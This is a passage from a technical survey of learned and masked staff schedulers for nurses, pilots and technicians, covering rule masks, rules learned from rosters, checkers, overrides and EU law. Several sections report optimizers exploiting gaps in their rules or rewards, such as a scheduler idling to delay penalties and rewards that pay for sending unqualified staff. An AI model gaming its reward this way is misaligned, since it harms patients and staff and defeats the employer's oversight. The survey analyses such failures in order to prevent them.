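Whether the third premise holds depends on the rule. If the agency forgets to write down a minimum rest period, nurses can make more visits, and each visit earns ten points. If it forgets the travel limit, the reward still subtracts a point for every five minutes of driving, which discourages many of the forbidden trips. If a rule has no effect on the reward, training neither encourages nor discourages breaking it.

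There is little evidence from scheduling. The clearest example is the spacecraft scheduler, whose mask allowed idling and which learned to idle repeatedly because that delayed the next penalty. The repair policy that ignored skill shows what happens when a rule has no direct effect on the program's choices. Random matching would lead to repeat visits for about 25% of advanced customers, and the policy's figure was only somewhat higher. But that policy followed fixed instructions and wasn't trained, so it doesn't test the full argument.

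*Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports related evidence from simulated robots. Across seven training methods, the correlation between reward and breaches of a speed limit ranged from 0.33 to 0.81, because faster movement earned more reward. For a limit on tilting, the correlation ranged from −0.27 to 0.22. Yet the robots broke the speed limit in at most 3.3% of steps and the tilt limit in 13% to 52%. Breaches that go with higher reward can therefore be rarer than breaches that don't.

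No workforce study appears to have tested the argument directly. A researcher could test it by removing a known rule from both the mask and the reward, training the policy, and comparing how often the policy breaks the rule before and after training.

### Learning limits from past rosters

Planners may follow rules they have never written down. In *Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling*, Paleja, Silva and colleagues (2019) describe experts in hospitals and factories who rely on "rules-of-thumb honed over years of apprenticeship". Interviews can uncover some of these rules but take time. In *A Study on Constraint Extraction and Exception Exclusion in Care Worker Scheduling*, Suenaga, Furuta and Ono (2025) say that the burden of interviews has kept most care facilities from adopting automatic scheduling. At the nursing home they studied, staff normally get a day off after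 a night shift. If that is impossible, the manager assigns a day shift and then a day off.

Past rosters are another source. Kumar, Teso and De Raedt (2018), in *Automating Personnel Rostering by Learning Constraints Using Tensors*, present a method that works in four steps:

1. It turns each roster into a block of zeros and ones that shows which nurse worked which shift on which day.
2. It calculates many totals, such as working days per nurse, nurses per day and the longest run of working days.
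3. It takes the smallest and largest value of each total as the limits. If nurses have always worked three to five days a week, it proposes a minimum of three and a maximum of five.
4. It discards limits that say nothing, such as a minimum of zero.

To test the method, Kumar and colleagues chose 11 rules based on the nurse rostering competition and had a solver generate 10,000 rosters that obeyed them. They measured *precision*, what share of the rosters allowed by the learned rules were lawful, and *recall*, what share of the lawful rosters the learned rules allowed. With 50 example rosters, precision was 100% and recall was about 90%. Learning took about six seconds.

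The test's design guaranteed perfect precision. Every example was lawful and the method could express every rule, so the learned limits could never be looser than the true ones. The method could err only by forbidding lawful rosters, which it did less often with more examples.

Real rosters may contain breaches, and a single one can raise the maximum that the method learns. If the true limit is five days in a row and a nurse once worked seven during a flu outbreak, the method learns a limit of seven. More data makes this error more likely. If 1% of past rosters contain a breach, a sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 200 has about an 87% chance.

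Suenaga and colleagues tried to remove these exceptions. They had 48 months of rosters from a nursing home with about 20 staff, and used 36 months for learning and 12 for testing. Their method lists the shift patterns of two to seven days that each person has worked, and treats patterns missing from the list as undesirable or forbidden. It also applies three filters:

- It ignores days when the number of available staff is less than 1.25 times the number needed. If a day needs eight people, at least ten must be available.
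- It ignores a person's roster for any month in which leave requests are high relative to assigned days.
- It drops patterns that occur too rarely.

The staffing and leave filters cut the number of individual patterns from 5,867 to 4,953. The discarded patterns included day shifts directly after night shifts. The solver then produced rosters for all 12 test months without breaking any of the hard rules the manager had named in interviews.

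Without the staffing and leave filters, the solver still met the hard rules but more often broke a soft rule against long runs of day shifts. Rosters from short-staffed days contained such runs, so the learned rules allowed them and the solver scheduled them. This is direct evidence that an optimizer will use a gap in its rules, although the optimizer here was a solver, not a trained policy.

The learned rules were also too strict. The method initially forbade shift patterns that nobody in the home had worked, but the solver could satisfy that restriction in only five of the 12 months. In the other seven, it had to turn some of the learned hard rules into soft ones.

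The data limit the test in two ways. For four years, the researchers' own program had drafted the home's schedules and the manager had revised them, so the learned patterns may partly reflect that program. The rules used for scoring came from interviews, so the test could not detect breaches of rules the manager had not mentioned.

Rosters reflect shortages as well as rules. The manager's rosters left an average of two leave requests a month unmet, and the cardiology department that uses Meier and colleagues' system left some duties unfilled. A program that learned minimum staffing from that department's rosters could treat an empty duty as acceptable.

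### Inferring rules from what planners avoid

*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* uses the planner's choices to infer what the planner thinks is forbidden. It assumes that the planner earns as much reward as possible while keeping c(s, a) ≤ 0 at every step, where s is the situation, a is the action and c is an unknown function. If the planner keeps passing up an action that would earn more, the method infers that a rule forbids it.

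*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes two alternating steps. The first trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current guess at the rule. The second adjusts that guess to separate the situations the policy reaches from those the expert reaches. The goal is a rule under which the policy behaves like the expert.

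Suppose B lives near V1, but the agency's planner always sends A to keep B free for V3. The first policy sends B because the trip is shorter, so the method wrongly infers that a rule forbids B from visiting V1. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that this is a general problem. The method tends to learn the set of situations from which failure is unavoidable, which is larger than the set the rule forbids. In a schedule, this means it forbids dead ends as well as breaches. That can be useful while conditions stay the same, but once the agency hires another nurse who can take V3, the learned rule forbids a good assignment.

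The method also needs evidence about actions that the expert never takes. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, note that earlier versions often gathered this evidence by trying actions that might break the rule, and that few guaranteed accuracy. They avoid these trials by using a learned model to generate variations on the expert's behavior that would earn more reward, and treating those variations as examples of what the unknown rule forbids. This works only if the expert would have taken the better option had the rule allowed it. A busy planner may have overlooked that option, in which case the program would learn a rule that doesn't exist.

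These experiments come from robotics, and there appear to be no published error rates for workforce schedules. *ILCL* (2025) uses a measure that suits rules spanning several steps, such as a day off after a night shift. It counts a whole run as a violation if any step breaks the true rule.

Another option is to imitate the planner without identifying any rules. Paleja and colleagues' method reached 88.22% accuracy on real planning data, so it got roughly one choice in eight wrong. Many of those errors may have been harmless differences in preference, but the accuracy figure doesn't show how many broke a rule.

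### How certain a learned rule can be

A mask built from a complete written rule carries a guarantee for every assignment the program checks, but with a learned rule the agency can only estimate how often the mask is wrong. If reviewers examine 300 randomly chosen assignments that the mask allowed and find no breaches, they can be 95% confident that the true breach rate is below about 1%. An agency that makes 1,000 assignments a week could still have up to ten breaches in that time. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, reviewers would need to check about 30,000 assignments without finding a breach.

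The sample should come from schedules that the trained policy produces. Past rosters could understate how often the learned rule wrongly allows an assignment, because the policy may favor exactly those assignments.

A safer way to use a learned rule is to ask the manager to confirm it. Kumar and colleagues' method produces readable limits, so a program can show the manager that no nurse has worked more than five days in a row in three years, and the manager can say whether this is a rule. If it is, a programmer can add it to the mask as a written rule, and its accuracy no longer depends on the sample. But past rosters contain no evidence of a rule that has never affected them, so the agency still has to ask about situations that have not come up, such as who may visit a patient with a new infectious disease.

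## What workforce studies masked and measured

Staff scheduling studies differ in which rules they put in a mask, the reward or a solver. A rule that appears only in the reward is a preference, even if the paper calls it a constraint. Some studies don't report violation counts, so readers have to work out from the formulas which assignments the program could have made.

### A mask without skills

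*NurseSchedRL* assigns home-care nurses to patients as requests arrive. According to its abstract, feasibility masks "ensure assignments respect real-world constraints". The mask allows a nurse to take a patient if the nurse is available, the patient is waiting and the distance between them is within a limit. Skills, fatigue and continuity of care appear only in the reward for an assignment:

R = 2.0 + 5 × (matching skills) − 0.0005 × (distance in km) − 0.2 × min(fatigue/60, 1) + continuity bonus

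Suppose a nurse has none of the skills a patient needs, is 20 km away, is at full fatigue and earns no continuity bonus. The reward is

2.0 + 0 − 0.01 − 0.2 = 1.79

The program therefore earns a reward by sending this nurse. A better match earns more, but the mask does not require a better match. The paper includes an idle action but does not state its reward. If idling earns nothing, sending an unqualified nurse earns more than sending nobody, unless the policy estimates that saving the nurse for later will earn more.

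In the three-nurse agency, this mask would forbid only the long trip from B to V2. It would leave eight pairings instead of four, and the extra four all send a nurse who lacks a required skill. On a normal day the reward might still be enough to prevent this, because no schedule earns more for skills than the lawful one. But the reward fails during a shortage, when the agency most needs the rule. If B is off sick, nobody at work has both skills for V3. A and C each have one of them, so sending either would earn about 7 points, even though neither is allowed to make the visit.

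The skill term also counts the skills a nurse has, not the ones that are missing. With the same distance and fatigue as before, the rewards are:

| Skills the patient needs | Skills the nurse can supply | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 6.79 |
| 3 | 2 | 11.79 |
| 3 | 3 | 16.79 |

Assigning a nurse who lacks one of three required skills gives a higher reward than assigning a fully qualified nurse to a patient with a single need. The other reward terms barely matter. A trip would have to be 10,000 km long to cancel out the reward for one matching skill.

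Even the travel rule is unclear. The formula calculates distance over the Earth's surface in kilometers, but the example limit is 30 minutes, and the paper gives no speed for converting between them. A 30-km trip takes 30 minutes at 60 km an hour, but an hour in city traffic at 30 km an hour.

The language model GPT-5 generated the data on nurses and rules. There are 40 nurses, and a simulator adds one patient every two steps on average, each with one to three needs from a list of eight. The generated data include maximum weekly hours and limits on shift length, but neither appears in the mask formula. The word "available" may cover them, although the paper does not define it that way.

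The only result is a training curve, which rises from about −32 to about +3 over 3,000 rounds and then levels off. The paper says that the policy beats simple heuristics and unconstrained reinforcement learning, but it gives no figures for either and no count of violations. The curve is also hard to reconcile with the formula. Under the formula, any assignment within 3,600 km earns a positive reward, so a total of −32 must include penalties that the formula omits, unless the plotted values have been shifted. The paper attributes low early rewards partly to frequent constraint violations, but a mask should have prevented violations of any rule it covered. The program itself may differ from the published description.

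### More rules in the mask

A study of a surgical ward at Tan Tock Seng Hospital in Singapore masks far more. Zhang, Tang and Lau (2025), in *A Nurse Staffing and Scheduling Problem with Bounded Flexibility and Demand Uncertainty*, had five months of data on the ward, which has 60 nurses. They divide its rules as follows:

| Hard rules | Soft rules |
|---|---|
| Shifts only at times the nurse has agreed to | Enough nurses for the expected patients |
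| Total hours within the range in the contract | Requests for particular shifts or leave |
| At most one shift a day | A limit on weekends worked |
| Only as many kinds of shift (morning, afternoon, night) as the contract allows | No single working day between two days off |
| No morning or afternoon shift right after a night shift | No night shifts on both days of a weekend |
| A set number of rest days in each period | |

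The learned program adds one assignment at a time, and a mask removes every action that would make the partial roster infeasible. Zhang and colleagues train it as a *generative flow network*, which draws complete rosters with probabilities proportional to their rewards:

P(x) = R(x) / [R(x₁) + R(x₂) + …]

where the sum runs over all possible rosters. A roster with twice the reward comes up twice as often. The program can therefore produce many good rosters in advance, and the hospital can pick the cheapest once it knows how many patients to expect, which is usually only a week ahead.

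The contract's minimum hours are harder to mask than its maximum. Suppose a nurse must work at least 160 hours in four weeks and has 130 scheduled with two days left to fill. Two 12-hour shifts would bring the total to only 154, so the roster can no longer meet the minimum. Only a look-ahead mask would prevent this, and it is unclear from the paper's short description whether it uses one.

Zhang and colleagues tested the learned method on 28 combinations of staff size and demand, with 10 to 40 nurses and randomly generated patient numbers. They compared its costs with those of a commercial solver given two hours per problem. The learned method's costs were 0.2% to 52% higher in 25 settings and 4% to 9% lower in the other three. Those three all had 40 nurses, and the solver reached its time limit in each.

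They report separate results for the real ward. No morning, afternoon or night shift was more than two nurses short or one nurse over, and the gaps added up to an average of 1.68 nurses a day. All the shortages were in the most junior of five skill groups. It is unclear whether the learned method or the solver produced these rosters. They also say the model does better than current practice, in which managers revise rosters by hand, but give no comparable figures for the managers' rosters. Like *NurseSchedRL*, the paper has no separate count of hard-rule violations.

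One hard rule in the study comes from contracts that limit some nurses to one or two kinds of shift, which makes their work more regular. As the share of nurses with such contracts rose, the share of requests that the roster could meet fell from about 80% to about 30%, partly because nurses asked for shifts that their contracts ruled out.

### Learned advice for a solver

Other studies leave the hard rules to a solver and use learning only to guide it. An early example is *NICE* (Kenworthy, Nayak and colleagues, 2021), which scheduled the crews of a military flying squadron. Its data covered 87 pilots with 32 different qualifications and 801 flights over about six months. Each flight has two or three places to fill. An integer program requires every place to have exactly one pilot, who must be qualified for it, not on leave and not on a conflicting flight. Cover is therefore a hard rule here,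 unlike on the Singapore ward.

The squadron also wants schedules that survive delays. If pilots have a few free days between flights, a late return is less likely to force a change of crew. An integer program can maximize these gaps, but it needs an extra variable for each pilot and each pair of flights close together, which can make it very slow. Kenworthy and colleagues instead trained a policy with a reward for longer gaps, then used its probabilities as weights in an integer program without those variables, which picks the lawful schedule with the highest total weight. The policy fills places one at a time, so its probabilities depend on the order. To reduce this effect, they ran it twice with the places in random order and averaged the results.

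To test the schedules, they delayed some of a week's flights by one to three days and counted how many crew assignments had to change. These are the averages for weeks with twice the usual number of flights:

| Flights delayed | Learned weights with solver | Solver without weights | Policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.99 | 2.99 | 59.2 |
| 50% | 3.17 | 5.01 | 51.2 |
| 75% | 3.32 | 6.32 | 43.1 |
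| 100% | 2.81 | 4.70 | 35.4 |

The combined method took less than two seconds on average, while the integer program that maximizes the gaps directly had produced no schedule after 90 minutes. In weeks with the usual number of flights, however, the integer program was about as fast as the combined method, and its schedules needed no changes. The learned weights were therefore useful only when the integer program was too slow.

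The policy alone did far worse, and the table may overstate its performance. It sometimes ran out of eligible pilots before filling every place, and Kenworthy and colleagues left those unfinished schedules out of its averages without saying how many there were. For a squadron that must crew every flight, the number of unfinished schedules matters more than the number of later changes. The researchers also skipped weeks in which no lawful schedule existed, so the results do not show how often the squadron would have been short of pilots.

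The network has one output for each pilot, so adding a pilot means retraining it. Until then, a squadron could give the new pilot a neutral weight and still get schedules that follow the rules, because the solver's rules do not depend on the network.

#### Monthly rosters for airline pilots

Airline planners group flights into trips that start and end at the same airport, then assign the trips to pilots for a month. Racette, Quesnel and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated windowing for the crew rostering problem with machine learning*, use a small neural network to help draft this roster. The network scores each possible assignment, and a program uses the scores to fill the roster day by day. A solver then improves the draft in overlapping ten-day windows, while the rest of the month stays fixed.

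The solver enforces four limits for every pilot:

- at most 85 flight hours a month
- at most six working days in a row
- at least ten days off a month
- at least 12 hours of rest between trips

The method generates complete monthly schedules for each pilot, keeps only the lawful ones and chooses one per pilot. It can therefore check a minimum, such as ten days off, over the whole month.

The researchers tested 12 versions of two large problems, with 230 to 429 pilots. The flights came from an airline's data, but they varied the number of pilots and generated the pilots' preferences. The last column shows the average loss in roster score compared with the standard solver.

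| Method | Average time | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard solver | 745 seconds | 0 |
| Standard solver, stopped early | 243 seconds | 1.97% |
| Windows without a learned draft | 44 seconds | 1.35% |
| Windows with a learned draft | 57 seconds | 0.90% |

The learned draft alone had a loss of 7.20%. Most of the speedup came from the windows. Adding the draft took 13 more seconds and cut the remaining loss by a third. With 15-day windows, the loss on the six hardest problems fell from 1.42% to 0.34%, but the average time rose from 63 to 165 seconds.

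Cover is a soft constraint in this model. A flight without a pilot adds a 100-point penalty, on the assumption that the airline will call in a reserve. The scores combine this penalty with pilots' satisfaction, so a small loss can come from either. The average gap between the standard solver and the windows with a learned draft was about 1,900 points, which could reflect slightly less popular rosters or 19 more flights without a regular pilot. An airline would want Racette and colleagues to report uncovered flights and pilots' satisfaction separately.

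### Rules given to a language model in words

A manager might prefer to describe the rules in plain language and ask a language model for the roster. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems* with 500 generated problems. Each problem lists staff, days and rules, such as who must work on a certain day or which shifts may not follow each other. The model fills in a table with each person's shift (day, late, night or off) for each day.

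Every problem has exactly one lawful roster, so a single wrong entry breaks a rule. Jeon and colleagues ranked the problems by how much trial and error an exact solver needed. The table shows the share of lawful rosters.

| Model | Easiest quarter | Hardest quarter | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 0.0% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.4, told to reason and check each rule | 91.2% | 14.4% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 92.0% | 77.6% | 86.0% |
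| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.6% | 8.0% | 34.4% |
| LLaDA-8B with search | 95.2% | 59.2% | 76.4% |

Extended reasoning made a large difference, but GPT-5.4 Thinking still broke a rule in 70 of the 500 rosters. Jeon and colleagues had already solved every problem with an exact solver to confirm that each had a single answer.

LLaDA-8B is a much smaller model, trained on 30,000 rosters. It can fill the table in any order and erase entries, much as a scheduler with backtracking can undo an assignment. The model's confidence, not a check of the rules, determines whether it revises a roster. Revising every roster lowered the share of lawful ones from 73.0% to 57.4%, because the model introduced errors into many that were already correct. Revising only the 98 rosters with low confidence raised the share from 73.0% to 76.4%.

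Of the 402 rosters the model left alone, 41 broke a rule, so confidence was still a poor substitute for a rule check. A short program that tested each finished roster against the rules would have caught all 41 and left the correct ones unchanged.

*SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) tested 13 language models on 149 nurse-rostering problems from established test collections. The models could not use a solver or other tools. The best of them, GPT-5.5, produced a lawful roster for 117 problems, or 79%. On problems from an international nurse-rostering competition, the average success rate across all 13 models again fell sharply with difficulty, from 97.0% on the easy ones to 1.7% on the hard ones.

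Sharma and Sharma also varied the names, wording or order in scheduling problems without changing their meaning. Across the types of problem they tested, this changed how many rules the models broke. Reordering the rules had the clearest effect, whereas rule order makes no difference to a mask.

Newer models would probably score higher than those in either test, but a high success rate is still not a guarantee.

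It is safer to have the language model write down the problem and a solver find the roster. In *ASTOR*, Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw (2026) have a language model translate a description into a formal language with separate places for hard rules and preferences. An ordinary program then converts the result into code for the solver Gurobi. On 355 problems with preferences, this method reached the correct optimal value 88.5% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the strongest alternative. It came first in three of four groups of problems, but not in the group of 15 nurse rosters.

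The remaining errors are in the formal model that the language model writes for the solver. If the language model omits a rest rule, the solver will enforce all the other rules and still produce an unlawful roster, which is the same failure as an incomplete mask. But a person can inspect and correct the formal model, then reuse it every month, whereas a language model that writes rosters directly can make a new mistake each time. The accuracy figure does not show how many errors involved legal rules, because Goel and colleagues count a problem as wrong whether the language model misread a hard rule or a preference.

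### Dispatch software and systems in use

In commercial software, an employer's settings can determine which rules are hard. ServiceNow's *Objectives and constraints used with Schedule Optimization* (2026) documents a product that assigns tasks to field technicians. The product separates weighted objectives from constraints, which every assignment must satisfy. The constraints include required skills, a maximum distance from the technician's home and a maximum travel time between locations.

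The employer can switch each of these constraints off. In one of the documentation's examples, the program can assign a task that requires skill level 4 to a technician with level 2 only if the skills constraint is off. The program also has an objective that penalizes under-skilled assignments, for tasks where the skill is optional. Employers with the same software can therefore have a hard skill rule, a soft one or none.

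Other switches affect working time. If the constraint for flexible breaks is off, the program may not schedule the break. Another setting lets technicians travel outside their shifts, so someone who starts at 9:00 could leave at 8:00 for a task an hour away. Under the Tyco judgment, that hour counts toward the EU's limits on working time if the technician has no fixed workplace.

ServiceNow publishes no violation rates or field results on this page and describes no learned policy. Meier and colleagues' hospital system is in daily use but relies on a solver. NASA's Carruthers scheduler uses a learned policy with a mask, but it schedules a camera, so its record provides little evidence about scheduling staff who fall ill, swap shifts or run late.

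### What a simulated workplace can show

A simulation is good for comparing methods because it can give two policies the same patients, absences and traffic, so any difference in the results comes from the policies. It can also repeat a rare event, such as three nurses falling ill on the same morning, thousands of times.

However, zero violations in a simulation can be weak evidence that a schedule follows the rules. If the simulator and the mask use the same code to decide what is lawful, the mask removes exactly the actions that the simulator would count as violations. For example, if both estimate travel time from straight-line distance, the simulator records no breach for a trip that takes too long by road. A separately written checker would catch coding errors in the mask, but it would miss this breach unless it also used different travel data.

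*NurseSchedRL* also uses invented staff and patients, and it deliberately gives the nurses skills that overlap with what patients need. That choice affects how often a patient has no qualified nurse and how often the policy could gain by sending an unqualified one. Even if the paper had reported a violation rate, an agency with only two wound-care nurses could not have expected the same rate.

Records from a real workplace, like those from the Singapore ward, make the mix of skills and requests realistic. But replaying old records assumes that staff would have worked the new roster as written. Nurses might have refused or swapped an unpopular shift, and a manager might have changed the roster before issuing it.

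A field study could count breaches twice, once in the issued schedule and once in the hours staff worked and the trips they made. If a month's schedule contains no breaches of the travel limit but the vehicle logs show 12, the mask applied the limit as written, and the agency should look for the cause in its travel forecasts, late changes or drivers' detours. If the schedule itself contains breaches, the fault is in the mask or the records it used.

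The table shows where each study or product places its rules and what it reports about violations.

| Source | What enforces the hard rules | What is only a preference | Data | Hard-rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *NurseSchedRL* | Mask for availability, waiting patients and distance | Skills, fatigue, continuity | Generated nurses and patients | Not reported |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mask or solver for hours, rest, contracts and shift patterns | Cover, requests, weekends | Hospital ward, plus generated tests | Not reported separately |
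| Kenworthy and colleagues | Solver for qualifications, leave, conflicts and cover | Free days between flights | Flights generated from squadron records | Zero by construction |
| Racette and colleagues | Solver for flight hours, rest and days off | Cover, pilots' wishes | Airline flights, generated preferences | Zero by construction |
| Jeon and colleagues | Nothing outside the language model | None | 500 generated rosters | 14% of rosters from the best model |
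| Sharma and Sharma | Nothing outside the language model | Penalties stated in words | 149 rosters from test collections | 21% of rosters from the best model |
| Goel and colleagues | Solver, using rules a language model wrote down | Preferences stated in words | 355 problems, 15 of them nurse rosters | Not separated from other errors |
| ServiceNow | Constraints that the employer switches on | Weighted objectives | Product documentation | Not reported |

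## Checks, overrides and legal duties

Few studies of masked schedulers report how often a finished schedule breaks a hard rule, so an employer that adopts one has to measure this itself. The employer also has to decide what happens when no lawful choice is left, and European law is adding duties that the employer cannot meet with a mask.

### What a breach can cost

A randomized trial in a Boston hospital provides some of the clearest evidence on long hours (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units*, 2004). On the traditional schedule, where every other shift lasted 24 hours or more, interns made 136.0 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days, 36% more than the 100.1 they made on a schedule without those shifts.

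A later trial in six pediatric intensive care units had the opposite result. *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) reported 97.1 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the shorter shifts and 79.0 on the longer ones. But each doctor on the shorter shifts cared for an average of 8.8 patients instead of 6.7. After the researchers adjusted for this, the shorter shifts were no longer associated with more errors. A limit on hours may therefore fail to protect patients if the hospital doesn't have enough staff to cover the work.

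Staff lose rest when a schedule exceeds the limit on hours, and they lose income when a program gives them fewer shifts. The employer risks compensation claims and fines like IndiGo's.

### A check for each condition

Each of the five conditions behind the guarantee needs its own check.

| Condition | Check | Example of a fault it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Complete rule | A separately written program tests each finished schedule | The mask leaves out the limit on nights in a row |
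| True records | A log keeps the data behind each mask, and staff compare samples with outside records | B's certificate has lapsed |
| Step checks that suffice | Generated test cases run whole schedules through the mask | Every step passes, but the week breaks the limit |
| An allowed action always left | An alarm counts the nurses still available for each visit | V3 is about to lose its only nurse |
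| Execution as checked | Staff compare planned hours with worked hours | A visit overran by an hour |

#### A separate checker

The checker reads the finished schedule and blocks it if it breaks a rule. A different programmer should write the checker from the text of the rules, without looking at the mask's code, because a checker that reuses that code repeats its errors. Suppose the code for an 11-hour rest rule ignores the change to summer time. A nurse who finishes at 21:00 and starts at 8:00 normally has 11 hours off, but has only 10 on the night the clocks change. The mask would allow the 8:00 shift that night, and so would a checker that used the same code.

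With fifty rules and a 1% chance of a coding error in each, a mask has a fault about 40% of the time. If a separate checker has the same error rate and its errors are independent, the chance that both programs get the same rule wrong is

1 − (1 − 0.01²)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

Real errors are not independent, because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986) by running 27 versions of a program, written separately from one specification, on a million test cases each. At least two versions failed together in more than 1,200 cases, far more often than independent errors would explain. If a quarter of the errors in the fifty rules come from wording that both programmers misread, the chance of a shared fault rises from 0.5% to about 12%. Somebody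 who knows the rules should therefore settle unclear wording before either programmer starts.

Separate code doesn't help if both programs read the same wrong record. If the staff database has the wrong expiry date for B's medication certificate, both allow the visit. The licensing body's register, the time clock and the vehicle logs can provide a second source to check these records against.

#### Generated test cases

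A checker for finished schedules can detect a mask that is too loose, but not one that is too strict, because blocked assignments never appear in the schedule. A test program can detect excessive strictness by feeding a lawful schedule to the mask one assignment at a time. The three-nurse agency's only full schedule has three assignments, which the program can make in six orders. The mask should allow every step in all six.

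To find the opposite fault, the test program creates random situations, takes actions the mask allows and runs the checker on the results. Random cases can miss faults at the edge of a rule. Suppose a mask allows visits exactly one minute too long, and the difference between a visit's length and the nurse's remaining time is equally likely to be any of 480 values. A thousand random cases would miss the fault about 12% of the time. The designer should add cases exactly at each limit and one minute on either side.

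Some tests work even when nobody knows the right answer. For example, lowering the travel limit from 30 minutes to 25 should never allow a pairing that was forbidden, and changing the order of the nurses in the database should not change who may visit whom.

#### Logs, alarms and worked hours

For each decision, the log should keep the mask, the records used to build it, the version of the rules, the chosen action and the rule that blocked each forbidden action. The masks take up little space. With 30 nurses and 200 open visits, a mask has 6,000 yes-or-no values, or 750 bytes, so the masks for 1,000 decisions fill less than a megabyte. If a nurse without a valid certificate makes a visit, the log shows whether the record was wrong or the mask didn't reflect it.

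An alarm should count the nurses available for each visit, not the total number of allowed actions, because a large agency can have thousands of allowed pairings and still have a patient whom nobody may visit. At the start of the three-nurse agency's day, V2 and V3 each have only one possible nurse, so an alarm for every such visit would sound twice each morning and the planner would soon ignore it. A better alarm would sound when a visit drops from two possible nurses to one during the day, or when two visits depend on the same nurse and she has time for only one.

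The agency can test the last condition by comparing planned hours with hours worked. If it does this daily, the mask can also account for an overrun on Monday before the scheduler assigns Friday's visits.

### When no lawful option remains

Suppose nurse C is off sick. V2 and V3 both need medication training and take two hours each. Only B has that training. B has two hours left, and B's trip to V2 exceeds the travel limit. The agency can lawfully fill V1 and V3 but not V2.

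The program can leave V2 unfilled. This breaks no rules and is reasonable if the visit can wait until tomorrow. If it can't, leaving it unfilled may harm the patient, so the program must alert somebody at once, saying which visit is open and which rules block it. An idle action that only leaves the visit off the schedule doesn't send that alert.

If the program passes the case to a person, that person can consider facts that the program lacks, such as whether a relative could give the medication. But that person needs time and authority. If the program passes on 20 cases a week and each takes 15 minutes, the work takes five hours a week. During a flu outbreak, all 20 might arrive in one hour, and handling them within that hour would take five planners.

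The program can also relax rules in a fixed order. Suppose the travel limit is the agency's own policy, and B has two contracted hours left but could legally work more. The agency may then offer B overtime.

| Rules relaxed | Visits the agency can fill |
|---|---|
| None | V1 and V3 |
| Travel limit | V1 and either V2 or V3 |
| Contracted hours | V1 and V3 |
| Both | All three |

If travel comes first in the order, relaxing it gains nothing by itself. It can also do harm, because the program might send B on the long trip to V2 and leave V3 open. The program should therefore apply a relaxation only after checking that it fills another visit, and only to that visit.

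The agency can write an exception into a hard rule instead of relaxing it, for example by allowing trips of up to 45 minutes if a visit would otherwise go unfilled and the nurse agrees. It should not relax licensing requirements or legal limits unless the law itself provides an exception.

The program can use these responses in sequence. It first tries the exceptions the agency has approved, then passes the case to a person. If nobody answers in time, it leaves the visit open and raises an alarm.

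#### Who sets the order

A developer can unintentionally set the order through the reward. If the reward subtracts more for an unfilled visit than for an hour of overtime, the scheduler will use overtime first. The employer is legally responsible, so it should choose the order openly. It needs clinicians to judge which visits can wait, staff representatives to discuss the extra hours and a lawyer to identify the rules the employer has no power to relax. They should agree on the order before a shortage, when there is time to consider who would be worse off.

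Sometimes the law sets the terms of an override. Part 117 of the US federal aviation regulations, which covers pilots of passenger airlines, requires 10 hours of rest before a duty period, including a chance for eight hours of uninterrupted sleep. If something unforeseen happens before takeoff, the pilot in command and the airline may extend the duty period by up to two hours. An extension of more than 30 minutes is allowed only once before the pilot's next rest of at least 30 hours. The airline must report such an extension to the regulator within 10 days and, if the cause was within its control, describe how it will prevent a repeat.

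A mask could enforce the rest period, the two-hour ceiling and the limit on repeated extensions, but it couldn't establish that a pilot is fit to fly. Part 117 requires pilots to declare their fitness before each flight, and an airline may not let pilots continue if they report being too tired.

### Overrides and human review

An unrecorded override can cause a correct mask to allow an assignment that breaks a rule. Suppose a manager phones B on Monday and adds a two-hour visit without entering it. The visit is lawful because B has two hours left. But the program still shows those two hours as available and later assigns V3, which puts B two hours over the limit. If managers change 1% of an agency's 1,000 weekly assignments in this way, ten assignments a week go unchecked, and the errors in the records affect later assignments too.

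Managers should therefore make overrides through the program. It can record who made the change, why, and which rule it affects, then update the nurse's hours and run the checker again. Entering a change must also be quick, or busy managers will arrange it by phone instead.

Human review before the agency issues the schedule is a weaker safeguard than it may seem. Direct evidence on how often people catch errors in schedules is hard to find, but there is evidence on a similar problem in medicine. In *Automation bias* (2012), Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt pooled studies of software that advises clinicians. They found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%) compared with working without the software. Reviewing a roster may be harder, because a breach can depend on hours spread over several weeks.

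An agency can test its reviewers by planting known breaches in draft schedules and removing them before the schedules are issued. If a reviewer finds 18 of 20, the estimated catch rate is 90%, but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 68% to 99%. Software should check whatever it can calculate, which leaves reviewers free to look for problems that no rule covers.

### The EU AI Act

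The EU's AI Act places extra duties on AI uses it classifies as high-risk. Point 4(b) of its Annex III, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems that decide the terms of a work relationship, monitor or evaluate workers, or assign tasks according to a worker's behavior or personal traits.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) place task allocation outside this part of the category if it uses only objective criteria, such as availability, a required accreditation or distance. The skill and travel rules in the agency's mask are such criteria. But the policy may use other information to choose among the actions the mask allows. If the network takes as input nurses' punctuality, patients' ratings or how often a nurse declines visits, the scheduler allocates work by behavior, even if the mask uses only objective criteria.

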